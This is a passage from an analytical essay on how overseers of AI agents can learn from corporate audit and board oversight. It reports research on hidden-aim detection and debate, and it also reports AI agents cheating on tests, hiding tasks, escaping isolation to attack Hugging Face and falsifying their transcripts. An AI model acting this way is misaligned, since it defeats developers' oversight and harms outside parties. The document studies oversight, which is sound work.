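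A confession made after the task cannot prevent harm. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to report their misbehaviour as it happens, which cut GPT-4.1's rate of successful, undetected attacks from 56% to 6%.

### Follow-up questions

Questions can also help an overseer judge an agent it did not train. Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Moderation by Interrogation*, simulated agents on a social network for bots. Some took part honestly, while others had concealed aims such as advertising a product or obtaining passwords. A moderator read each agent's post and then asked up to three questions:

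- an unexpected question about how the agent had produced the post
- a request for details that somebody could check
- a confident claim about the agent's purpose, which invited a correction

The moderator, itself a language model, estimated how probable an answer would be if the agent had each of five possible aims, then updated the probability of each aim. It did not judge whether the answer sounded honest. The researchers measured performance with a version of the F1 score that also gave credit for identifying the right aim. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Questioning raised the score from 0.610 to 0.736, and from 0.604 to 0.684 in communities that the system had not seen.

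The results depended heavily on how the overseer used the answers. A language model that simply read the same answers and gave a verdict scored only 0.655 in the familiar communities. When the researchers instructed malicious agents to appear innocent under questioning, this model caught 52.6% of them, down from 63.9%, while the moderator that compared probabilities did slightly better than before. Asking for checkable details added no measurable benefit, probably because nobody checked them.

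A model's activations may also reveal more than the words of its answer. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that both denied having a certain goal, which researchers had trained into only one of them. The two transcripts had the same structure, and no reader could have told which denial was false. A probe on the activations caught 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagged 3% of the true ones. To detect the lie, the overseer needed both the power to question the model and access to its internals.

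However, adding a question does not consistently improve detection. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) tested a probe with and without an added exchange in which the user asked whether the model had responded truthfully. The exchange made little difference overall, though it improved detection with Llama models on some datasets and worsened it with Qwen models.

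### Running the model again

An AI overseer can come close to repeating a past decision with clearer instructions to see whether the system would have acted differently, which a board cannot do for an acquisition its managers made last year. Ozer and Nti reran their programming tasks with one added sentence instructing the agent to follow the specification over a contradictory test, leave the test failing and explain why. The seven models did not cheat in any of 280 episodes.

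The agents' reasoning in the original runs showed that they had already recognised the conflict, so what the sentence added was how to resolve it and that reporting it was acceptable. A developer who learned this could correct the instructions at once, whereas an agent's own account of why it cheated might have been wrong.

In another condition, some models cheated less when the instructions mentioned that a human auditor would review every file change. Kimi K3 cheated in 26 of 60 episodes instead of 57, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 97% to 75%, while three other models hardly changed. These comparisons were exploratory, and the planned test, which pooled five of the seven models, found no statistically significant effect. Still, an overseer who saw a drop as large as Kimi K3's should be wary of any evaluation that the model can recognise.

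Asking the models beforehand would have been misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the improper shortcut in all 200 hypothetical dilemmas, then cheated in 103 of 120 programming episodes.

Ozer and Nti controlled both versions of the task from the start. Someone investigating a real incident would need the same model version, instructions, tools and starting conditions, and would have to repeat the run enough times to distinguish the effect of a change from chance. A right to rerun a model is therefore of little use if the developer may delete the old version or has not recorded the environment.

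### Cross-examination and debate

In experiments on cross-examination, a judge usually has to choose between two answers to a question. In consultancy, one expert argues for one of the answers, and the judge can question the expert. In most studies, the expert's answer is wrong half the time. In debate, two experts argue for opposite answers.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about short stories that the AI experts could read but the judges could not. The experts could quote from the story, and software checked whether each quotation was genuine. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used similar questions with both human and AI experts.

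| Experiment | Judges | Correct with no expert | Correct with one questioned expert | Correct after a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, AI experts | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI experts | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human experts | People | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, AI experts | People | Not tested | 80% | 78% |

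Questioning one expert, a setup called consultancy, was better than having no expert, and debate was usually better still. But the advantage of debate did not come from the judge's questions. Khan and colleagues found that people who could question the debaters were exactly as accurate as people who only read the debate. In consultancy, the most common error was that the judge failed to draw out the passages that would have exposed a wrong answer. Unlike the verifier in an interactive proof, these judges did not know which questions would expose a false claim.

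In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) let a single AI expert choose which answer to defend. The AI judge found the expert equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against the expert, the judge accepted slightly fewer right answers and rejected many more wrong ones. But on questions where the judge had the same information as the experts, debate gave little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

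*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps to explain these mixed results. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic then agreed or disagreed. Adding the critic helped the judge in three of five pairs of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat what the critic had said. Later rounds of argument added no measurable benefit, so a single independent critique gave most of the improvement. In preliminary tests, letting the judge ask questions had no significant effect either.

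Debate can also affect human and AI judges differently. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), about half of the human judges began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single expert barely changed it. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but appeared to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%. A developer should therefore test its automated judge before relying on debate.

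These results favour a right to appoint a capable critic over a right only to ask questions. The critic needs access to the same material as the system it criticises, because much of the benefit in the story experiments came from an opponent who could find and quote the missing passage.

### When the system lies

An untrustworthy system may lie in response to any question the overseer asks. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) gave GPT-4.1 a hidden task alongside the user's task and told it to keep the hidden one secret. When questioned directly, it never admitted the hidden task (an F1 score of zero). They then trained it on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer had been correct. The score rose to 0.98, although the model still carried out its hidden tasks as successfully as before. The hidden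 task in this experiment was a written instruction, and a model might be less able to report an aim it had acquired during training.

Even a dishonest answer can help an overseer who treats it as a claim to check. If an agent says that it never opened a customer database, the database's log can prove it wrong. A vague answer such as "I followed my instructions" gives the overseer much less to check. Asking before revealing what the logs contain also helps, because the system then cannot fit its answer to them.

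Direct questions also make it harder to mislead by omission. Some of the cheating agents in Ozer and Nti's study truthfully reported that all the tests passed. If someone had asked them whether the code followed the specification, they would have had to admit that it didn't, evade the question or lie.

Unlike a person who misleads a British auditor, a model can't be prosecuted for a false answer. But its developer can treat a proven falsehood as a reason to stop the agent and investigate, even if the original action might have been an accident. The overseer should first establish that the model had the correct information, because models also describe themselves wrongly without any sign of deception.

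Accusing an AI system seems to be a poor way to get the truth from it. In the game *RogueAI* (2026), players questioned two AI agents to find the deceptive one. They were right in 50.6% of sessions with a direct accusation and 60.2% of those without, though players who were already doing badly may have been more likely to accuse. The most common tactic was asking both agents the same question, but it was not associated with significantly better results.

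An AI overseer can take that tactic much further by asking a thousand copies of one model the same question. Unlike managers, fresh copies cannot agree on a story or remember earlier questions. Using them also avoids a distortion that Ozer and Nti observed when they asked models to choose between money now and more money later, then told them to answer as if under pressure. The shift towards immediate money was about 4.5 times as large when the pressure instruction came as a follow-up as when it came in a new conversation, apparently because the models treated the repeated question as a request for a different answer.

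Repetition can also compensate for unreliable answers, but it helps less when copies of a model share the same weaknesses. If each copy had an independent 20% chance of reporting an internal state, the rate that Lindsey found, the chance that at least one of ten copies would report it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Copies' answers are not independent, however. Li, Phuong and Tan put each question to GPT-4.1 ten times for every transcript and got no admissions before the extra training. Disagreement between copies is much stronger evidence of a problem than agreement is of accuracy, and it is a good reason to check the logs, although honest copies may also differ by chance.

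The overseer can learn more from the thousand copies by giving half of them one version of the instructions and half another. If the two groups behave differently, that is evidence about what causes the behaviour, even if every copy would lie about its reasons.

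## Evidence from companies on what access changes

Researchers cannot rerun a company under different rules, as they can an AI model. To learn what an information right changes, they look for cases where the law gave an overseer access to some companies but not to similar ones. The best example comes from American attempts to inspect foreign auditors.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to check the firms that audit companies on American stock exchanges. It began inspecting firms outside the United States in 2005. *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility* (Shroff, 2015) describes these inspections. Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, mainly by risk, read the working papers (the auditor's record of its tests and evidence) and meet the people who did the work. They also examine how the firm controls quality,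 including how it pays and promotes its partners. Inspections take place every year at firms with more than 100 clients registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and every three years at other firms.

American law requires these inspections wherever the auditor is based, but some foreign governments refused to allow them. Two auditors could therefore do the same job for the American market with only one facing inspection.

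### Auditors with and without inspectors

Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared the two groups on three outcomes:

- how often auditors issued a going concern opinion, which warns that a client may not survive
- how often they reported material weaknesses, meaning serious faults in a client's controls over its accounts
- how far clients practised earnings management, meaning the use of accounting choices to make profits look better or steadier

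Auditors open to inspection gave more warnings and reported more weaknesses, and their clients managed earnings less. The pattern held in countries with and without a local audit regulator.

Governments chose whether to admit the inspectors, so the two groups of countries may have differed in other ways. But Lamoreaux found no observable difference between the groups before inspections began, which counts against explanations based on lasting national differences. Something else could still have changed in the countries that allowed inspections, and Lamoreaux presents the result as an association. The outcomes are also indirect. Auditors who fear an inspector might issue needless warnings to protect themselves, although that would not explain why their clients managed earnings less.

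Lamoreaux measured access, so an auditor counted as open to inspection whether or not anyone had yet visited. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality...?*, looked at actual visits and their effect on clients without a US listing in 55 countries. They found that an auditor's first inspection improved the quality of these clients' audits beyond the effect of the threat of inspection alone. The PCAOB selects audits of SEC-registered clients, so its inspectors would not have reviewed these audits, and the auditors seem to have changed how they worked in general.

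*PCAOB International Inspections and Audit Quality* (Krishnan, Krishnan and Song, 2017) found a similar improvement among clients listed in the United States. These clients had lower abnormal accruals around the time of a first inspection. Abnormal accruals are the part of reported profit that comes from accounting estimates and that the state of the business does not explain.

Inspections may also have a drawback. Lamoreaux, Myers and Snow (2024) studied real earnings management, in which a company changes how it runs its business to reach a profit target, for example by postponing maintenance or cutting research. Companies did this more after inspections began, especially those with less ability to manage earnings in other ways. An auditor can challenge a dubious estimate but has little reason to object to a lawful decision to cut research, even if it damages the company. Some managers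 therefore seem to have switched to a method that auditors don't police. In a loosely similar way, AI models that developers penalised for writing about cheating went on cheating without mentioning it.

### What investors do with an inspection report

A better audit is useful to outsiders only if they have reason to trust it. Shroff compared companies within the same country to test whether inspections of their auditors helped them raise money. None of the companies was subject to American securities regulation. The PCAOB inspected the auditors of one group because those auditors had other clients registered with the SEC. The other group's auditors had no such clients. The two groups faced the same laws and economy, and Shroff matched them on growth opportunities and access to finance.

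The method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in the other:

effect = (T₁ − T₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

T₀ and T₁ are the averages for companies with inspected auditors before and after the event, and C₀ and C₁ are the averages for the comparison group. If new capital rises from 5% to 7% of assets in the first group and from 5% to 5.6% in the second, the estimated effect is 2 − 0.6, or 1.4% of assets.

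*Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* (Shroff, 2019) reports that companies raised additional outside capital worth 1.4% of assets and increased investment by 0.5% of assets after their auditor received a report with no deficiencies. For a company with $1 billion in assets, that is about $14 million in capital and $5 million in investment. The effects were larger for companies that had difficulty raising money and in countries where no local regulator inspected auditors.

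The effect on financing was also stronger in countries with low corruption and a strong rule of law. Inspection reports therefore seem to be more useful where courts and officials are reliable, and may be a poor substitute for them. Lenders also appeared to use financial covenants more. These are promises in a loan contract, such as keeping debt below a certain level, and they protect the lender only if the borrower's figures are accurate.

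The estimate holds only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the inspections. Shroff's 2015 draft supports this by showing that their borrowing and investment had moved in parallel beforehand. It also excludes companies that changed auditors, so a switch to a better firm cannot explain the result. But the published estimate concerns auditors who received good reports, and it combines the effect of inspecting them with the effect of telling investors. A secret inspection might improve the accounts without helping a company to borrow. Publication took an average of 863 days in the draft's sample.

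Share prices provide weaker evidence that investors value access. *Market Reaction to the PCAOB's Inability to Conduct Foreign Inspections* found that prices fell in May 2010, when the PCAOB named companies whose auditors it could not inspect, but the fall was not statistically significant after controlling for other factors. Prices rose in January 2011, when the PCAOB announced that it could inspect British firms, and this rise remained significant after the same adjustment. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, used the staggered start of inspections and found that investors reacted more strongly to unexpected earnings after inspections began, as they would if they trusted the figures more.

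### The dispute over auditors in China and Hong Kong

China blocked full inspections for longer than most countries did. Chinese authorities relied on state secrets laws, among other grounds, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2022). In 2020, the US Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which would ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not fully inspect its auditor for three consecutive years. Congress later shortened the period to two years. In 2021, the PCAOB formally found that it lacked access to firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. Fifteen firms there had recently signed audit reports for 191 public companies with a combined value of about $1.9 trillion.

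The two sides signed an agreement in August 2022. The PCAOB (2022) set three conditions for complete access and tested each that autumn, sending more than 30 staff to Hong Kong over nine weeks.

| Condition | What happened in the test |
|---|---|
| The PCAOB alone chooses the firms, audits and possible violations to examine | It chose two firms and eight audits, including kinds that China had previously withheld, such as those of large state-owned companies |
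| Inspectors see complete working papers and can keep what they need | They read thousands of pages without redactions and received copies in two batches |
| The PCAOB can interview, and take testimony from, everyone involved in an audit | It listed its witnesses on 22 August and finished taking testimony on 11 November |

Each condition removes one way for an auditor to steer its own inspection. If it could choose the files, it would offer its best work, and if it could redact them, it might remove the page that mattered. Interviews let inspectors ask about work that nobody wrote down. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach had a much weaker right to choose what they examined, since they covered seven questions agreed in advance.

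The test also showed why an overseer should be able to change its selection. On the first day of fieldwork, one firm disclosed new information relevant to that selection, and the PCAOB added another audit. If the list had been fixed, the inspectors would have learned of a better target but been unable to examine it.

The Chinese authorities still had some control under these conditions, because they arranged for the witnesses to appear and so knew who would testify. The working papers were also the auditors' own records, so even unredacted copies show only what an auditor recorded. An inspector who doubts that a test took place needs evidence from another source.

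In December 2022, the PCAOB declared that it had complete access for the first time. In 2023, it reported serious deficiencies in all four of the audits it inspected at KPMG Huazhen and in three of the four at PwC Hong Kong. Such a deficiency means that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, though the client's accounts may still have been correct.

The deficiency rate for all firms that the PCAOB inspected in 2022 was 40%, according to Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement*. If each of the eight audits had independently had a 40% chance of being deficient, seven or more would have been deficient less than 1% of the time. But the inspectors had deliberately included sensitive audits, and audits by the same firm share its methods, so these eight can't be used to estimate a failure rate for Chinese auditors in general. The PCAOB said the findings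 were consistent with other first-time inspections around the world, which suggests the problem had less to do with China than with the lack of earlier inspections.

The Chinese government controlled the files and had refused this access. Congress obtained it by threatening a trading ban that would have hurt Chinese companies and their shareholders instead. A single episode cannot prove that the threat caused the change, but the agreement came within a year of the formal finding, after requests had long failed.

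The agreement has lasted, though American officials have questioned whether China is honouring it. In February 2026, SEC chair Paul Atkins told senators that new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance on audit deal*, 2026). In October, PCAOB chairman Demetrios Logothetis watched inspections in Shanghai and met senior officials in Beijing. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) describes this as the first visit to the mainland by a head of the PCAOB and calls continued complete access the key to cooperation. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) describes the trip as part of an effort to preserve the agreement.

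The PCAOB has also used its wider access to punish auditors. According to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board PCAOB Enforcement Activity*, the PCAOB completed 66 cases against non-American audit firms and their staff from 2022 to 2025, more than half of the 123 in its history. These cases came from many countries, so the agreement with China can explain only some of them.

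### What a falling failure rate can hide

The deficiency rate is an obvious but imperfect measure of whether inspections work. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results for 2025* reports that the share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies at the American arms of the Big Four, the largest accounting networks, fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Two smaller firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, still had rates of about a third.

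CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) questions the improvement in inspection results. The deficiency rate would fall if auditors did better work, but also if inspectors chose easier audits or applied a milder standard. To help tell these explanations apart, a second team could re-inspect a random sample of the same audits without knowing the first team's results. A drop in alerts from an AI developer's monitor is similarly ambiguous, because a monitor that has become worse at detection also raises fewer alerts.

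The studies of foreign inspections mostly avoid this problem because they measure outcomes that the PCAOB does not score, such as going concern opinions and borrowing.

### Outside directors and the cost of information

Directors already have extensive rights to a company's records, so research on boards can show what happens when directors have similar rights but some find them harder to use. *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) uses the reforms that followed the Enron scandal, which required audit committees to be made up entirely of outside directors. Some companies already complied, while others had to change their boards. Studying these required changes helps because a company that chooses freely might appoint outsiders because it is in trouble.

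The study used stock market analysts' forecasts to estimate how hard it was to learn about each company. Information is probably easy to get when many analysts follow a company and their forecasts are accurate and close together. Adding outside directors improved performance at these companies but worsened it at companies where information was hard to get. A study of the average company could miss both effects because they offset each other.

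The study does not show what caused the harm. Outsiders may have replaced people who understood a complicated business, uninformed directors may have made poor decisions, or chief executives may have told a more independent board less, as Adams and Ferreira's model predicts. Its measure was how easily the market could understand a company, which is only a rough guide to what information directors received. Even so, the study is good evidence against strengthening a board while leaving it badly informed.

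For *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2013), Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach read the minutes of board and committee meetings at 11 companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. Directors received only one option on 99% of the issues. They disagreed with the chief executive 2.5% of the time and asked for further information or an update on 8% of issues.

Low disagreement does not prove that these boards were passive, because managers may have dropped proposals they expected the directors to reject. The sample is also small and unusual. But a board given a single option can compare it only with alternatives the directors think of themselves, and these directors seldom asked for more material. A right to information on request would have affected only a small part of their work, and for the rest they depended on what managers gave them.

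None of this research identifies the report or question that would have prevented a disaster. Lawsuits and investigations provide that detail, but they begin with companies that failed. Other companies may have had boards that knew just as little and come to no harm. The three cases below therefore illustrate how information can fail to reach an overseer, but not how often this happens or how much a better system would help.

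### Blue Bell and the warnings that stopped with management

The duty under Delaware law to set up a reporting system and respond to its warnings dates from a 1996 case about the health care company Caremark. Plaintiffs rarely win such cases, because they must show bad faith, not just poor judgement.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker. In 2015, listeria in its products caused an outbreak that killed three people. The company recalled all its products, stopped production and laid off much of its workforce. A stockholder sued the directors.

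According to the complaint, Blue Bell's management had received warnings for years. Government inspectors had found problems at the plants, and tests in 2013 and 2014 had repeatedly detected listeria. The board's minutes recorded no discussion of these results. The company had no board committee for food safety and no procedure requiring managers to report on it. The directors heard some favourable news but not the serious warnings.

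The company answered that it had safety manuals, that government inspectors visited its plants and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. Delaware's Supreme Court did not consider this enough, because those arrangements informed the managers or the government and did not ensure that the board would hear about contamination. Food safety was central to a company that sold only ice cream, so the court let the claim proceed.

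The board needed a rule that sent certain laboratory results to the directors automatically, whatever the managers thought of them. More testing would not have helped, since the results already existed. A right to ask for results would have been less useful than an automatic rule, because directors who had heard mainly good news had little reason to think they needed to ask.

The stockholder had used the right to inspect books and records to obtain the board's minutes. The minutes did not mention the issue, which became evidence that the board had not discussed it. Stockholders can still obtain minutes after Delaware's 2025 amendment, but e-mails that might explain such an omission are now much harder to get.

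### Boeing and safety reports without a schedule

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. In September 2021, the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed a claim against the company's directors to proceed. The stockholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board did not regularly discuss it and that managers had no duty to report on it at set times.

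Boeing's directors received some information about safety when management decided to provide it, but it often concerned production schedules or the company's reputation as much as the aircraft. Employees' safety complaints had no reliable way to reach the board. After the first crash, the directors got much of their information from the chief executive and the press.

Blue Bell's board also had no regular reports, but Boeing's case shows more clearly why a schedule is useful. If a report is due every quarter, its absence is a warning, and so is a report that leaves out a subject it covered last time. When managers report only as they see fit, directors cannot tell whether silence means all is well. The German rules on quarterly reporting give a board this advantage, though the statute does not list product safety, so a company would have to add it.

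Both rulings came before trial, when Delaware courts assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. The directors of both companies then settled, for $60 million at Blue Bell and $237.5 million at Boeing. So no court decided at trial what the directors had known, or whether a better reporting system would have prevented the deaths.

### Wirecard and documents that came through the company

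At Wirecard, a German payments company, the overseers had strong rights but used only some of them. The company claimed to hold €1.9 billion in trust accounts in Asia, about a quarter of its total assets. Its auditor, EY, approved the accounts for years. The *Financial Times* reported in 2020 that for more than three years EY had failed to ask a Singapore bank directly about the money, relying instead on documents and screenshots supplied by Wirecard and a trustee.

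After journalists and investors publicly questioned Wirecard's accounts, the supervisory board engaged another firm, KPMG, in October 2019 for a special audit. In April 2020, KPMG reported that it could not confirm whether much of Wirecard's business with outside partners in Asia was real, partly because it had not received the documents it needed. The report left open whether the business did not exist or only the records were missing.

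In June 2020, two banks in the Philippines that supposedly held €1.9 billion for Wirecard said that the company was not their client and that the documents showing the balances were false. Wirecard then admitted that the money probably did not exist, and filed for insolvency on 25 June.

The banks' replies were independent evidence, whereas the earlier papers had passed through parties that could have forged them. A more thorough review of those papers might have exposed an inconsistency, but a consistent forgery would have looked just like an honest record. The auditors could contact the banks without a new law, but they needed to treat confirmation directly from the banks as indispensable for a sum that large.

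Germany responded with the Financial Market Integrity Strengthening Act of 2021, which gave audit committees the right to question department heads. This right makes supervisory boards less dependent on top managers, but it would have exposed the missing money only if a department head knew about it and was willing to say so.

The Act also dealt with the problem more directly, by making BaFin, the federal financial regulator, responsible for the first stage of checks on listed companies' accounts. A private panel had previously done this work, and it depended on the companies' voluntary cooperation. BaFin can compel answers from a company and demand information from third parties, including auditors and banks, so it can compare what the company says with evidence from people the company does not control.

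### Which lessons depend on limited time

Many of the rules for human overseers exist because people have little time. The PCAOB examined eight audits over nine weeks in 2022, so its choice of targets largely determined what it could find. Directors meet a few times a year, so a short report on a fixed date is more useful to them than unrestricted access to the archives. Duchin and his colleagues' results probably also depend on time, since a director with a week to study a complicated company would be at less of a disadvantage than one with an evening.

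An automated monitor can read every action log as the agent works, so it has less need for quarterly summaries or for a small sample chosen by risk. But Aether's monitors often did worse when they saw everything, and the people who investigate alerts have time to read only a few. The board of an AI company has no more time than Boeing's did, so it needs scheduled reports on safety even if its software checks the agents continuously.

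The lesson from Wirecard depends much less on how much time the overseer has. Reading forged bank statements faster does not help a monitor unless it can also query the bank. The same is true of the PCAOB's conditions on selection and redaction, because a faster reader cannot recover a file that someone else has kept out of the sample. Speed would not have helped at Blue Bell either, because the managers already had the test results and no one had a duty to pass them on.

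## Evidence from investigations and monitoring of deployed AI agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. With some safeguards switched off, it ran thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face between 10 and 13 July. Many had tasks that could not be solved as intended, and their main aim was to learn how an automated scorer worked so they could cheat it. An unreleased research model powered about 95% of the agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its agents were responsible.

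OpenAI then let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, examine what the agents had done. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The report describes their access and its limits in unusual detail, so it is also good evidence about oversight.

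### What OpenAI provided

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, although the original plan was for a single visit of two days. They received:

- about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs, with the raw chain of thought
- more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged
- conversations with nine OpenAI researchers
- free use of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse this material, worth about $400,000

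OpenAI said it had blocked both its own researchers and the investigators from accessing the unreleased model. The investigators also could not take data directly from OpenAI's systems and had to request each dataset.

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and continued attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. The seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI had asked to add, covered the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, any concealment or collaboration, and whether the test itself had encouraged the misconduct. They did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked.

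OpenAI had the right to redact the report and used it. It limited the published version to 30 excerpts of raw reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some details of the main model's training and use. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise in the report.

The limits on dates and questions probably kept more information from the public than the redactions did. Readers can see that a passage has been redacted and ask why, but an investigator who isn't allowed to study the safeguards produces no findings about them to redact.

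### How the third visit changed the findings

On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators later asked for broader data. OpenAI said this would take substantial extra time, so the investigators continued with what they had and planned to describe the gaps in their report.

During the second visit, they measured the size of the gaps by drawing 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and searching the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they could find the author of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity.

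OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. In a new sample of 100 messages, they traced 93 to a specific action and concluded that six more came from agents in the dataset.

This check was possible because the message board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. Someone with only the transcripts could not have told how many were missing. An overseer who must let the overseen party choose which records to hand over should therefore ask for a second, overlapping record and compare the two.

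With the fuller data, the investigators could follow how hundreds of agents had divided up the work. Before, they had been unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation was. They also learned that a name that kept appearing in the messages, which they had mistaken for a stage in a project, belonged to an agent that was assigning work to many of the others. Most importantly, they discovered that agents had falsified parts of the transcripts. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as writing that the investigators' understanding "shifted greatly" on this last visit.

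The investigators' report would have missed the falsification without the third visit. They had no right to demand that visit, which took place because they had a persuasive statistic and OpenAI chose to act on it.

### Records that the agents had falsified

In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, an agent had falsified the record of what happened. Every case the investigators found was a small test and easy to recognise. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, which they wrongly expected to check how they had obtained their answers. They seem to have rarely aimed to deceive people.

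The true number is probably somewhat higher. An early search for deception missed the falsified records, and a later search designed to find them missed at least one known case. Subtler falsification might leave no trace. Wijk and colleagues doubt that subtler falsification happened on a large scale, because they would have expected to see attempts between the crude tests and a perfect forgery.

Some agents also edited log files they could access. This did not affect the transcripts, because OpenAI recorded those separately. Keeping a log out of agents' reach therefore stopped them from editing it, but did not stop them from corrupting some of the information before it was logged. A log on the developer's server is independent evidence about an agent only if the agent also cannot control the systems that supply the log's data.

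The chain of thought was more reliable here than the record of actions. Agents wrote openly about their plans to alter the transcripts, and a search for attempts to disguise their reasoning found none. The investigators are not sure why, but one explanation they suggest is that OpenAI tries not to train models on their chains of thought, so the agents may have had no reason to expect a scorer to read them. If so, this practice preserved some of the best evidence in the case.

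Records held by other companies provided another check on the transcripts, similar to asking the banks directly about Wirecard's money. Hugging Face's forensic analysis identified roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Hugging Face also reported cutting off the intruders on 13 July, which matches the transcripts. However, intruders who gain enough control of a victim's systems may be able to alter its logs as well.

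Even the honest records were incomplete. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and none gave the time of each action. The investigators had to estimate these times from clues such as dates in the agents' results. They checked a few estimates against exact times from OpenAI and found them accurate to within minutes, but they warn that others could be wrong by hours. A duty to record the time of every action would have made these estimates unnecessary.

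### Analysis by a model that had taken part

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the three investigators could not read them in six days. They relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also too much to check properly. The investigators ran twelve automated searches of the full dataset but had little time to study the results of three.

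The analysis contained serious errors. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports Greenblatt's complaint that the analysis was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it replied that the first summary might have made the behaviour sound too worrying. The investigators found no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed.

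The evidence only partly supports Fortune's conclusion that monitoring chains of thought may not be a very effective defence. Reconstructing how hundreds of agents cooperated over several days is much harder than noticing that one agent is writing about breaking into another company, so a monitor that only has to raise an alarm could do well where these analysts struggled. But a monitor that accepts an agent's excuses would fail at both tasks.

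The investigators say they could not have done the work in the time available without AI. They might have reduced the risk of relying on it by using models from several developers. Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a forum post about the report, asked whether OpenAI had allowed this, which the report does not make clear. OpenAI had asked METR to use only OpenAI's models in its earlier comparison of monitors. A right to inspect a very large set of records should therefore include the right to choose the tools for reading them. The overseer could also insert a few known cases of misconduct into the records and count how many each model finds.

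### A strong precedent, or a favour from the company

Shortly before the investigation began, METR published a list of what it considered necessary for a thorough inquiry. The table compares The Decoder's summary of that list with what OpenAI granted.

| What METR says a full inquiry needs | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the model behind about 95% of the agents |
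| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | Nearly complete transcripts for the main week of the attack, but only on the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None; the agreed questions excluded the origins of the behaviour |
| For the deepest inquiries, experiments that remove parts of the training data | None |
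| Weeks or months | Six days on the premises |

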